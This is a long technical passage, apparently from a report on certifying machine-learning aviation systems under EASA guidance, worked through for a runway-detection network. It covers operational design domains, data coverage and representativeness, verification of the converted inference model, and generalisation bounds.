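The manufacturer sets those tolerances in advance, as part of the implementation requirements (IMP-01). It then lists every conversion and optimisation (IMP-04) and verifies that none of them has harmed the properties it wants to preserve (IMP-06). Unless it does the complete verification on the aircraft's hardware, it also has to assess how the differences between the two platforms might affect the model (IMP-07). Engineers run the test set again on the inference model (IMP-08) and repeat the stability and robustness tests (IMP-09 and IMP-10).

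Engineers need to compare the two models' outputs image by image, because an overall score can miss differences between them. Over 3,488 test images, the converted detector could miss five runways that the original found, find five that the original missed, and still get the same score. Even perfect agreement covers only the images tested, and EASA expects IMP-06 to need specific methods, such as formal proof.

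Durand and colleagues largely avoid the question by calculating their final performance figures on the inference model. They accept quantisation because the conversion is deterministic and those figures already include its effects. This is sensible and makes equivalence less important, but some evidence still comes from the original trained model. If the developers derived a generalisation bound for that model, they need some reason to believe it also holds for the converted one.

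The surrounding work is more familiar. Programmers develop the code that runs the network under existing software standards (IMP-05), and engineers check its speed and memory use. They then test the constituent on its target computer, and again with the real sensors connected (IMP-11). The second test might reveal that the aircraft's camera sits at a different angle from the one that took the training images.

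### Checking the checks

Before the manufacturer can finish, reviewers check the verification itself. They confirm that the test procedures were right, that someone has explained every discrepancy, and that each requirement has a test (LM-16 and IMP-12). Under DM-08, they also reconsider whether the ODD and the data sets were appropriate. They can't complete the DM-08 review until the inference model has passed its tests on the target hardware, because a failure there may show that the data were inadequate.

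At this stage, EASA asks for performance results that cover every *pair* of ODD parameters, whereas engineers of ordinary software look for untested code. Suppose the ODD has ten parameters, such as visibility and sun angle, each divided into five ranges. There are nearly ten million possible combinations of all ten parameters, but only 1,125 combinations of two ranges from different parameters, which is a manageable number to cover. Covering every pair can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach.

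The last step, DA-10, returns to conventional engineering. The manufacturer verifies that the constituent meets its requirements when fully integrated into the aircraft system, which should catch faults in how the parts work together.

### Independence and control over versions

In this process, "independence" can mean either that the test images give developers no information they could have used in training, or that someone other than the developer checks the work. Durand and colleagues combine the two by having a certification team take a share of the images from every collection campaign before the engineers see any of them. The team runs each candidate model on these hidden images and returns only the results, so that engineers cannot raise the score by looking at the test.

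How much independence a manufacturer needs depends on the development assurance level. For each objective at each level, EASA either requires the manufacturer to meet it with independence, requires only that the manufacturer meet it, or leaves it to the manufacturer's discretion. The system's AI level also affects which objectives apply. Conventional practice sometimes allows a lower development assurance level for a component if another component can catch its failures. Durand and colleagues add such checks around their detector, including a comparison with satellite positioning. However, EASA doesn't currently allow such reductions for items inside the AI/ML constituent.

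These steps depend on knowing exactly which data and model the evidence concerns. Under CM-01, the manufacturer must keep the collected data, all three data sets and the tools that transformed the data under configuration control, with recorded versions and approved changes. Durand and colleagues give each image and label a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file. They also record the software versions, initial weights and random seeds for every training run.

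They argue, however, that certification strictly needs only the finished model and the test set. In their view, testing can qualify a network just as it qualifies a hardware part. But they weaken this argument by also asking the manufacturer to confirm that no test image played any part in development, which nobody can confirm without a record of the training and validation data.

### The life cycle in draft ED-324 / ARP6983

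SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, have been drafting a joint standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, around the same W. According to their presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standard covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and only up to level C. The steps correspond roughly as follows, based on Bezzecchi and colleagues' description.

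| EASA's step | Main objectives | Nearest process in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the constituent | DA-02 to DA-09 | Requirements and architecture, followed by validation |
| Data management | DM-01 to DM-07 | Data management |
| Learning process management and training | LM-01 to LM-07 | Model design |
| Verification of the learning process | LM-08 to LM-15 | Verification |
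| Implementation and verification of the inference model | IMP-01 to IMP-11 | Implementation and verification of the constituent |
| Independent verification of data and learning | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 | No separate process |
| Verification of requirements | DA-10 | Conventional system verification |

The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE allows a machine-learning constituent to contain several pieces of software and hardware or to sit inside a single one. For example, a large runway detector might be spread over a specialized chip and an ordinary processor, while a small network might fit within one program. Existing standards govern each piece, but as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, nobody can check piece by piece whether the installed network still matches the trained one. The chip and the program may each meet their specifications and still produce the wrong runway corners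 together, so engineers have to compare the installed network with the trained one after integration.

Both versions of the W rely heavily on process, which worries the FAA. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency would prefer more emphasis on evaluating the deployed system, with specific evidence of, for example, its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Durand and colleagues take a similar position. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, though. A measured error rate means little if the test images leaked into the training set, and only control of the process can rule that out.

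### What an engineer can trace

Suppose the detector must work on wet runways at dusk. An engineer can trace this requirement to the matching conditions in the ODD, then to the data requirements, the images that meet them, the version of the training set containing those images, and the model version trained on it. From there, the engineer can trace it through each conversion to the inference model and its test results under those conditions.

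Investigators can also use the records to trace an error back to its source. If the detector misplaces a corner in service, they can identify the model version and the images used to train it, and may find that one labelling firm marked the wrong edge of every wet runway. They could then use the records to find other models trained on the same labels.

The traces would not show which weights cause the mistake. In ordinary software, an engineer who corrects one line can often use the traces to limit what needs retesting. But correcting the labels and retraining the detector may change every weight, including those that affect dry runways at noon, so the new version needs to be verified as a whole.

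Even the data may not be fully traceable to its source. The runway detector started from weights that others had trained on large public photo collections, which were not gathered with an ODD in mind. Durand and colleagues recommend the same traceability for reused models as for a manufacturer's own, but say only that this would "in theory" make it possible to reproduce them. EASA requires an assessment before any reuse (RU-01), including whether the model has adequate documentation. For many open models, a manufacturer could trace the weights only as far as the site they were downloaded from.

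## How can data take the place of a written specification?

Nobody has written a definition of a runway that a computer could apply to a camera image, so labelled images serve as that part of the specification. A reviewer can use the operational design domain (ODD) to judge whether they are the right images, because each condition in the ODD sets a requirement for the data.

### Writing the ODD

Under EASA's guidance, engineers start from the operational domain (OD), the conditions in which the whole system must work, and derive the ODD of the AI/ML constituent from it. They add parameters that a pilot wouldn't mention, such as image contrast or blur from vibration. The ODD's ranges can be narrower than the OD's, for example if the network needs better weather than the rest of the landing system. Occasionally they are wider, because training on steeper approaches than the aircraft will fly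 may improve the network's performance on normal ones.

EASA's worked example, Daedalean's visual landing system, has eight main parameters: altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast. The table gives a similar list for the runway detector, restricted to open, paved runways in daylight without snow. The two path angles come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset of runway images, and the other figures are illustrative.

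| Parameter | Included range | Expected in service | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway | 0.5 to 5 km | Whole range on every approach | Satellite positioning |
| Vertical path angle | 1.8° to 5.2° | Mostly near 3° | Satellite positioning |
| Lateral path angle | 3° left to 3° right | Mostly near 0° | Satellite positioning |
| Runway width | 23 to 60 m | As at the airports served | Airport database |
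| Runway surface | Dry to standing water | Mostly dry | Airport reports |
| Visibility | 3 to 50 km | Mostly above 10 km | Weather reports |
| Sun's height | 0° to 70° | Depends on timetable and season | Calculation from time and place |
| Sun's direction | Dead ahead to directly behind | Depends on timetable and runway | Calculation from time and place |
| Image brightness | Limits from camera trials | As in flight trials | The image |
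| Image blur | 0 to 3 pixels | As in flight trials | The image |

The table has a third column because EASA defines an ODD by distributions as well as ranges. EASA also expects engineers to record how parameters depend on each other, which is hard to do in a flat table. This table allows a distance of 5 km with a visibility of 3 km, so the detector would have to find runways that the camera cannot see.

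Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, acknowledge this weakness in the tables they use. EASA's guidance requires an ODD but doesn't explain how to derive one, so their framework, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), provides a method. Engineers first describe how people will use the system, including scenarios outside its intended conditions. They list the relevant features of the scenery, the environment and the moving objects, and mark each as included or excluded. Then they restate these features as the constituent will perceive them, add the characteristics of the sensors, and search standards and existing datasets for anything they missed. Subject-matter experts review the result.

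One step is to trace the signal's path to the sensor. For the runway detector, engineers would follow sunlight to the runway, then back through the air and into the camera. At the camera, they might realize that the table above has no row for dirt on the lens.

Werner and colleagues tried the framework on a collision-avoidance system. They list 16 attributes for its horizontal function, compared with six in an ODD that an EASA research project had written for the same use. The shorter list left out the type of aircraft, so a dataset that followed it could have included helicopters. The longer list is better, but nobody has shown that it is complete, and the framework's own developers made the comparison. They also assumed that pilots react instantly and that satellite positions contain no error.

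Most of the distributions were left blank, to be filled in after data collection. This is risky because a dataset will always match a distribution that someone copied from it. Checking whether the dataset is representative therefore requires an outside reference. For the runway detector, engineers could use airport weather records and the position signals that aircraft broadcast, which show how steeply and how far off-centre pilots actually fly.

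### From conditions to data requirements

The manufacturer next writes data quality requirements (DQRs) for the data's accuracy, origin, format, labelling, integrity and coverage of the ODD. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* describes how to translate constraints on a landing system into image properties that a reviewer can verify.

The range of distances in the ODD translates into a range of runway sizes in the images, which a program can check from the labels. For example, if the camera's image is 4,000 pixels wide and spans 60°, a runway 45 m wide is about 31 pixels wide at 5 km and about 312 pixels wide at 500 m.

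The same geometry affects how accurate labels must be. A sideways error of two pixels corresponds to about 3 m on the ground at 5 km, and about 30 cm at 500 m. Vertical errors are much larger on the ground because the camera sees the runway at a shallow angle. On a 3° approach, marking a corner two pixels too high at 5 km moves it roughly 55 m along the ground. A single limit in pixels would therefore allow very different errors in metres, with the largest on distant runways, where the corners are hardest to see.

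In EASA's example, several people work independently on labelling and checking, and reviewers inspect samples under ISO 2859-1, a standard for accepting or rejecting batches of goods. This kind of sampling usually rejects batches with many wrong labels but can miss occasional mistakes. If reviewers check 200 random labels from a large batch and reject it if any are wrong, a batch with 5% bad labels will almost never pass, one with 1% will pass about 13% of the time, and one with 0.1% will pass about 82% of the time.

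Inspection also fails to catch a mistake in the labelling instructions. At some airports the pavement begins well before the threshold, the line that marks the start of the part available for landing. If the instructions say to mark the start of the pavement, the labellers and inspectors will all agree on the wrong runway corners. EASA's example includes a comparison with other data sources, and surveyed runway coordinates would reveal this error.

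Faulty records can also mislead reviewers. EASA calls a value an "inlier" if it falls within the ODD only because of a data error. For example, if someone records a distance of four nautical miles (7.4 km) as four kilometres, an image taken outside the detector's range appears to be within it and is wrongly counted towards coverage at 4 km.

Provenance requirements let engineers trace such an image to its source and confirm that nothing corrupted it on the way. They also cover timeliness, because an accurate photograph of a runway can become useless if the airport later repaints the markings.

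To keep the test data independent, the developers in EASA's example kept each landing in one data set. They also separated runways, so that they could evaluate the network on runways that were not in the training data. Separate groups prepared the development and test data, and nobody labelled the test images until the test phase, which made it harder for developers to tune the network to them.

The manufacturer checks all these requirements during data management (DM-07) and again in the final review (DM-08), when it also confirms that the test set covers the whole ODD.

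### Completeness and representativeness

EASA calls a data set complete if it "sufficiently" covers the entire operational design domain, and lets the manufacturer define what is sufficient in its data quality requirements. A data set is representative if the distribution of its key characteristics is similar to that of the inputs in service. These two goals conflict. If a low sun over a wet runway occurs in one approach in a thousand, a representative set of 5,000 approaches will contain about five examples. Developers can collect more, but then the condition will be more common in the data than in service.

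They can correct for this by weighting the results. Suppose the detector fails on 5% of hazy images and 0.1% of clear ones, and half the test images are hazy although haze affects only 1% of approaches. The unweighted failure rate is 2.55%. The weighted rate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.15%. Its accuracy depends on the estimate of how common haze is. If haze affects 3% of approaches, the rate rises to about 0.25%.

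For simple parameters, standard statistical tests can compare a data set with the expected distribution. The chi-square test takes the difference between the observed and expected counts in each category, squares it, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. Suppose weather records suggest that 1,000 approaches should include 700 to dry runways, 200 to damp ones and 100 to wet ones, but the developers have 760, 180 and 60. The total is

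60²/700 + 20²/200 + 40²/100 ≈ 23.1

With three categories, the usual limit is 5.99, so the data fail. But if the developers had collected only 100 approaches in the same proportions, the total would be 2.3 and the data would pass. A pass is therefore weak evidence when the data set is small. The developers also have to count approaches, not frames, since a hundred frames from one landing all show the same wet runway.

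For a continuous quantity such as glide angle, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. EASA wants manufacturers to set the requirements for a method before choosing one, which makes it harder to pick a test just because the data pass it.

EASA points out that such tests may be too shallow for images, because two sets can match in brightness and altitude but look nothing alike. One alternative is principal component analysis, which reduces each image to two or three numbers that engineers can plot. Gaps or clusters in the plot may indicate missing or overrepresented kinds of image. Another is a distribution discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that data belong to the intended distribution. It has to give suitable data a high probability and unsuitable data a low one.

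### How many combinations can the data cover?

Completeness looks easier to measure, because engineers can divide the ODD into boxes and count the images in each. With ten parameters in five ranges each, the number of boxes is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

A dataset of 100,000 images would cover about 1% of the boxes, even if every image fell in a different one. Engineers can remove the boxes that describe impossible conditions, but millions would remain.

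This is why EASA asks only for coverage of pairs. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of ranges, so there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations to cover.

Covering each pair once is a weak requirement. Each image has one value for each parameter and so covers 45 of the 1,125 combinations, which means a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them all. EASA's wording sets no minimum number of images per pair, so the manufacturer has to choose one based on the statistical claim it wants to make.

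A test set can also have many frames but poor coverage. Durand and colleagues' 3,488 test images came from nine flights. Five of the parameters in the table above hardly change during a landing: the runway's width and surface, the visibility, and the sun's height and direction. Those five form ten pairs, with 250 combinations of ranges in total. Each flight covers one combination per pair, so nine flights could cover at most 90, however many frames the camera took.

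Going from pairs to triples raises the number of combinations from 1,125 to 15,000. Instead of covering every triple, a manufacturer can select some for their risk, such as a low sun, directly ahead, reflecting off a wet runway. It then claims coverage of all pairs and of a named list of dangerous combinations, a claim that a reviewer can check.

EASA distinguishes edge cases, which are rare in one parameter, from corner cases, which are rare in at least two at once. If a very low sun and poor visibility each occur in 1% of approaches and are unrelated, both occur together in one approach in 10,000. But they may be related, since mist often forms around dawn. Engineers who assume independence would then underestimate how often this corner case occurs.

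### What the available tools can measure

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for this kind of work. The six-attribute ODD also came from this project. *MLEAP Final Report* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, May 2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. The researchers reviewed over 80 references and tried the most promising methods, first on small data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks such as finding damage in photographs of aircraft.

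None of the methods Belkacem and colleagues tested could isolate even a subset of the factors. Most of the tools had been built for other purposes and measured completeness or representativeness only indirectly. The results were "fuzzy in the information they provide" and needed careful expert analysis. Some methods worked only on tables of numbers, and the experiments on speech produced nothing helpful. Belkacem and colleagues found the results encouraging overall and rejected few methods, but they concluded that no single tool was enough for any one problem.

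They recommend using the ODD to decide what data to collect before training, then using the trained model's mistakes to find where the data are thin. This is sensible as long as the mistakes come from the validation set, not the test set.

MLEAP did not include a runway detector, so its findings are indirect evidence here. They still mean that a manufacturer can't simply run a program and report that its images are 98% complete. A person has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, as EASA says in its guidance.

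### Filling the gaps with synthetic images

Flying in search of rare conditions is slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers also generate images by computer. The first version of LARD had over 17,000 synthetic images, made with Google Earth Studio, and more than 1,800 labelled images from real landings. According to the project's page, deel-ai's *LARD dataset*, the second version has over 100,000 synthetic images of runways at about 250 of the world's busiest airports. The images come from five sources, including satellite imagery and two flight simulators. That variety should make a network less likely to learn the look of one source instead of the look of runways. The second version also adds airports with several runways and corrects some unrealistic approaches.

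Synthetic images come with labels, because the generator can use the positions of the runway and the virtual camera to calculate where the runway's corners fall in each image. This removes the inconsistency of labelling by hand, but an error in the runway database will affect every image of that runway in the same way.

The number of images is also a poor measure of completeness for another manufacturer's ODD. LARD's second version assumes ideal weather and visible threshold markings. Its developers started with the 300 busiest airports and dropped some because the available imagery was poor. A detector for light aircraft would also need to cover small airfields, for which good imagery may be hardest to find.

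Developers can also modify real images by rotating, cropping or flipping them, but each operation must suit the task. Mirroring a runway image is harmless when training a network to find corners, but it would train a network that reads runway numbers on backwards numbers.

EASA accepts synthetic data to fill gaps, but ideally wants a test set of real images, with synthetic ones added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of normal flight. It is cautious because simulated rain varies only in the ways its programmers provided for. If they left out the streaks that drops make on a lens, the streaks will be missing from every simulated image, however many are generated.

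### Conditions that nobody listed

All of these checks depend on a list of parameters, and someone had to think of each one. Suppose a company builds a solar farm beside a runway, and the detector mistakes the long bright rows of panels for runway edges. The table has no parameter for solar farms, so an image of this airport taken on a normal approach in good weather would fall within every range and count towards coverage.

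EASA calls such data "novelty". It lies inside the ODD as written but should be outside it, and would be if the engineers had included another parameter. A reviewer can't detect this problem from the coverage figures. Suppose the test images cover all 1,125 pairs, and the engineers then add an eleventh parameter for nearby objects that resemble runways, also divided into five ranges. There are now 55 × 25 = 1,375 pairs. If no existing image contains such an object, the images cover only 50 of the 250 new pairs, and coverage falls from 100% to 85%.

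Werner and colleagues follow the car industry's convention of assuming that any attribute missing from the specification has no effect on the system. They add that developers must validate this assumption, but to do so developers first have to name the attribute, which they failed to do when writing the specification.

A longer list would not fully solve the problem either, because, as EASA concedes, it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". The distribution discriminator helps somewhat, because it works on the image itself and might flag the solar farm as unusual before anyone has added solar farms to the list. But developers have to show that it rejects unsuitable images, and they will test it with the kinds they think of.

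EASA's main reply is that engineers revise the ODD as they train and test the network, and experts review it. Tools that highlight the pixels behind an output can also help by showing that a network relies on an object beside the runway. These steps will catch many omissions. However, EASA suggests that engineers could stop revising the ODD once the model meets certain performance requirements, and meeting them is poor evidence that the most important omissions have been found. A condition missing from the ODD is probably missing from the test images too, so failures in that condition wouldn't lower the test score.

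Data from operation are more useful here, because they don't depend on anyone's foresight. In EASA's example, the system records its outputs and compares them with satellite positioning and, where available, the radio beams of an instrument landing system. If a solar farm shifted the detected runway by fifty metres, the records would show the disagreement, and engineers could add the new condition to the ODD and collect images of it. But an aircraft has to encounter the problem first. That may be acceptable for a display that a pilot can ignore, but it is much harder to defend for a detector that steers in low cloud.

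Written requirements have omissions too, but in ordinary software the design limits their effects. A program that uses only height and runway visibility to decide when to sound an alert cannot react to a solar farm, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading the code. The network in EASA's example receives colour images 512 pixels square, or 786,432 numbers per frame, and any of them might affect the result. Nobody can rule out an unlisted influence by inspecting the network, so developers can only test for the influences they have thought of.

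A manufacturer can reduce the problem by making the ODD smaller. Instead of covering all paved runways between 23 and 60 m wide, it could name twenty runways and photograph each in every season. Far fewer surprises would remain. However, the detector would be less useful, and someone would have to watch for new construction at all twenty airports.

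## What do generalisation bounds prove about a trained network?

Even a well-chosen test set is a tiny sample of what the runway detector's camera will see in service. A generalisation bound uses the error rate measured on a sample to set an upper limit on the error rate for all images from the same source. Under Objective LM-04 of EASA's guidance, the manufacturer "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds".

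### What LM-04 requires

The objective goes back to CoDANN, the 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean. CoDANN looked for guarantees in statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when success on examples carries over to new cases. EASA defines the generalisation gap of a trained network as

G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the error on the training data and E_out is the expected error in operation. A bound then has the form

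P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the manufacturer will tolerate, and δ is the chance it accepts of being wrong. Suppose ε is 0.01, δ is 0.001, and the detector misplaces 0.2% of the runways in its training images. The manufacturer can then claim an error rate below 1.2% in service. The claim needs δ because an unusual batch of images can make a poor detector look good. With δ at 0.001, fewer than one in a thousand manufacturers using this method would claim too low an error rate.

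The manufacturer proposes its bound while planning the training and, under LM-14, checks it on the test set afterwards. If the final performance figures use a different measure of error from the bound, the manufacturer has to explain the difference. EASA expects both objectives to be harder to meet for networks that learn without labels, which is one reason it would at first accept such networks only at development assurance level D.

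There are two main ways to get a bound. The first uses the complexity of the network and the amount of training data. EASA concedes that for large networks this often gives bounds too high to be useful, unless the training set is unreasonably big. The second uses test images and doesn't depend on the network's complexity, but the manufacturer then needs a large test set as well as a training set.

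### A limit from independent test images

To get a test-set bound, the manufacturer first freezes the detector, so that nothing about it depends on the test images. The manufacturer then decides what counts as an error, for example placing any corner more than ten pixels from its true position. Each image counts as either an error (1) or a success (0). The unknown long-run error rate is p, and the rate observed in n test images is q. The danger is that q is well below p by chance.

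Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality limits the chance that q falls short of p by t or more. The proof has three steps.

1. Give each image a score of p minus its result, so that the scores average zero in the long run. The sample misleads by t or more when the scores add up to at least nt. Now take e to the power of s times that total, where s is any positive number. A quantity that is never negative cannot often be large if its average is small, so the chance of being misled is at most the average of this quantity divided by e^(snt).
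2. Because the images are independent, the average of the whole is the product of one factor per image. Each score varies over a range of only 1, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is then at most e^(s²/8).
3. The chance is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snt). The best choice of s is 4t, which gives e^(−2nt²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

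true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 100,000 independent images and 99.9% confidence, δ is 0.001, ln(1/δ) is about 6.91, and the margin is √(6.91/200,000) ≈ 0.0059, or 0.59 percentage points. If the detector misplaced 100 of the 100,000 runways, an observed rate of 0.1%, the manufacturer could claim that the true rate is at most 0.69%.

Most of that limit is margin, because the inequality has to cover every possible error rate, including 50%, where luck has the most influence. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution brings the limit down to about 0.135%. When there are no errors at all, the exact calculation is short. A detector with error rate p gets through n independent images without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.001 gives

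p = 1 − 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁵

or about one image in 14,500. (A rate per flight hour is a different quantity and takes further assumptions.)

The formula applies only to an error that engineers can score image by image. Durand and colleagues report their runway detector's results on validation images as average precision, 0.89 for the box around the runway and 0.99 for its corners. Average precision is calculated by ranking all the detections together by confidence, not by averaging separate scores, so engineers cannot simply add a margin of 0.59 points to it. A manufacturer would first have to choose a pass mark for each image.

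If half of the 100,000 images show haze, as in the earlier weighting example, the developers can still get a bound. They bound the error separately for hazy and clear images, using δ/2 for each, and weight the two bounds in the same way as the error rates. The margin is then 0.87 points instead of 0.59.

If the developers use the test images to choose the best of fifty detectors, they must replace δ with δ/50, because the chance that at least one scores misleadingly well by luck can be fifty times as large. This raises the margin only to 0.74 points. Even a billion candidates would raise it only to 1.18, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. The correction is valid only if all the candidates exist before anyone sees a result. It does not cover a fifty-first detector that the developers design after studying the fifty scores.

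### Bounds from the training images

Test flights are expensive, so a bound computed from the training images would be useful. But training selects a network because it does well on those images, and it selects from an enormous number of candidates. A network with ten million eight-bit weights has 256^10,000,000 possible settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 55 million. With 100,000 training images, correcting for the number of candidates would produce a margin of about 1,665 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the resulting bound is true but useless, and researchers call it vacuous.

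Counting settings exaggerates the problem, because many settings behave alike. In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis published an analysis that led to a better measure, now called the VC dimension. It is the largest number of inputs for which a family of models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A straight line on a sheet of paper, for example, can divide three points in all eight ways if they are not in a row. No four points allow all sixteen, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018) list the VC dimension among the classical measures of what a model can express, along with Rademacher complexity, which is how well a family of models can fit random labels.

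In their textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning*, Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar give the standard bound for a family with VC dimension d and m training images:

true error ≤ training error + √(2d ln(em/d) / m) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

The last term is the familiar margin from the test-set bound, and the middle term is the price of complexity. If d is 10 million, the middle term drops to 0.1 only when m reaches about 17 billion images. EASA prints a slightly different version,

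G < √((d ln(2m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

which needs about 7.3 billion. A camera taking ten frames a second would need 54 years to collect 17 billion images, and consecutive frames would be nowhere near independent.

A complexity term of 0.1 is also far too large, since it adds ten percentage points to the bound on the error rate. Under the textbook formula, reducing it to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 370 trillion images. These formulas cover only yes-or-no answers. A network that outputs the positions of corners needs a related measure of complexity, or a pass mark that turns each output into a yes or no.

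### Networks that can memorise anything

This approach would fail even with a better estimate of the VC dimension. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed why in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained the same image network twice on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. Both times, the network learned to reproduce every training label. On new photographs, the network trained on correct labels was right about 86% of the time, while the one trained on random labels was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

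A bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of images must hold for both networks. The network trained on random labels had a gap of about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large for the other network too, although that network's gap was about 14 points.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the weights training produced. Many of these bounds use norms, which measure the overall size of the weights, on the theory that a network with small weights is effectively simpler, but this theory has a poor record. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues warn developers in *MLEAP* that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a manufacturer that used one to choose between two detectors might pick the worse one.

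*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) reports a similar problem. Networks trained on more data made fewer errors on new data, but several published bounds got worse.

Nagarajan and Kolter also built an example in which uniform convergence, the style of proof behind most complexity bounds, fails. Such a proof limits the gap for every network in some set at once. A smaller set makes the bound tighter, so they allowed the smallest reasonable one, containing only networks that training would be likely to produce. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point lay on, and it did well on new points. Then they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points were as typical of the task as the originals, but the network got nearly all of them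 wrong.

This prevents uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. For almost any data set, training could have produced some network that is accurate in general but fails on that data set. The largest gap among the networks that training could produce is therefore close to 100%, and a bound that covers all of them must be at least that large.

The example is artificial, and Nagarajan and Kolter claim only that real networks may have the same problem. The problem doesn't affect the test-set bound, which applies to a single network that the developers fixed before drawing the test images.

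### Compression and PAC-Bayes

Compression makes a bound tighter by shrinking the number of candidates. Suppose the developers agree on a code for describing networks before they see the training data, and the trained network turns out to have a description of b bits in that code. The bound becomes

true error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where n is now the number of training images. A network of ten million eight-bit weights takes 80 million bits to write out in full. If the developers could squeeze it into 10,000 bits without losing accuracy, the margin with 100,000 images would fall from 1,665 percentage points to about 19. A network that had memorised random labels would not compress nearly as well, because its description would have to contain the labels.

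EASA mentions compression as a way to get stronger bounds. But such a bound applies to the compressed network, so the manufacturer would have to install that network in the aircraft or show that the original behaves the same way.

The bounds proved for real image networks have been weak. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) compressed a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and proved that its error rate was at most 96.5%. Guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound shows that the network had learned something, but a bound this high could not justify trusting a network with a safety-critical task such as landing an aeroplane.

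PAC-Bayes bounds, whose name combines "probably approximately correct" with the statistician Thomas Bayes, replace the code with probabilities. Before training, the developers choose a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights. After training, they choose a second distribution, usually the trained weights with some random noise added. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far this distribution has moved from the prior. One common form of the bound is

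average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

If the network still works with a lot of noise in its weights, the developers can use a broad second distribution, which keeps KL small. Roughly speaking, a network that doesn't need precise weights hasn't stored much detail about its training images.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) made this practical for neural networks in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. Their network, with about 470,000 weights, decided whether a handwritten digit was below five. They trained it in the ordinary way on 55,000 images, then adjusted the noise to make the bound as small as possible, reaching a KL of about 5,100. The formula above would give a limit of about 24%, and the sharper version they used gave 16.1%. The noisy network's error rate on test images was 3.4%. When they repeated this with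 random labels, the limit came out above 100%, as it should. They put the VC dimension of the same network at around 26 million, so the figure of 10 million used above for a runway detector is generously low.

The formula bounds the average error over all the noisy versions of the network, which is a problem for certification. The guarantee applies to a system that draws new random weights for each image, but an aircraft would use one fixed set. That set may well be better than the average (Dziugaite and Roy's original network had an error rate of 1.8%), but the bound doesn't prove that it is.

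*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) has since reduced these limits substantially, to a few per cent for handwritten digits. Much of the improvement came from using some of the data to choose the prior and computing the bound on the rest, which makes the method resemble an ordinary test. If the prior already contains the finished network, KL is zero, and with 100,000 fresh images and 99.9% confidence the remaining margin is 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.59 for the plain test-set bound. The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that the images used to compute the bound can also help train the network, which matters most when images are scarce.

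In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues apply the compression approach to language models. Their bounds tighten as models grow, provided that the training text grows in proportion. The proof does not assume that successive words are independent, which is encouraging for work with video. But the result bounds the average quality of predictions on text, not the frequency of dangerous errors. It also requires far more words than weights, about twenty to one, whereas runway detectors usually have many more weights than training images (Durand and colleagues used 28,442 images).

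### What happened when MLEAP tried the bounds

MLEAP, the EASA research project that examined measures of completeness, also studied generalisation bounds. Belkacem and colleagues updated CoDANN's classification of the bounds, then tested some of them on miniature networks with small data sets. The bounds behaved differently depending on the network's architecture, so conclusions from one method did not carry over to others.

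The same pattern appeared in the project's three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and advising drones on how to avoid collisions. For moderately sized networks, some methods gave precise limits on the gap, which strengthened confidence that performance on the test data would persist. For deep networks, the results were inconclusive.

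A precise bound is useful even if it only covers moderately sized networks. Collision avoidance networks, for example, replace large tables of numbers and take only a few inputs. A manufacturer might use complexity bounds for these networks and a test-set bound for a camera network. MLEAP had no solution for networks like the runway detector, which takes in hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

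Belkacem and colleagues also question whether the error rate is the right quantity to bound. The target for finding aircraft damage was 95% accuracy, and they ask how the errors in the other 5% are distributed. Missing one small dent in twenty may be tolerable, but missing every lightning strike is not, even if the overall accuracy is the same. Since every bound depends on assumptions about the data, they recommend supplementing bounds with statistical hypothesis tests, simulation of different scenarios and conformal prediction.

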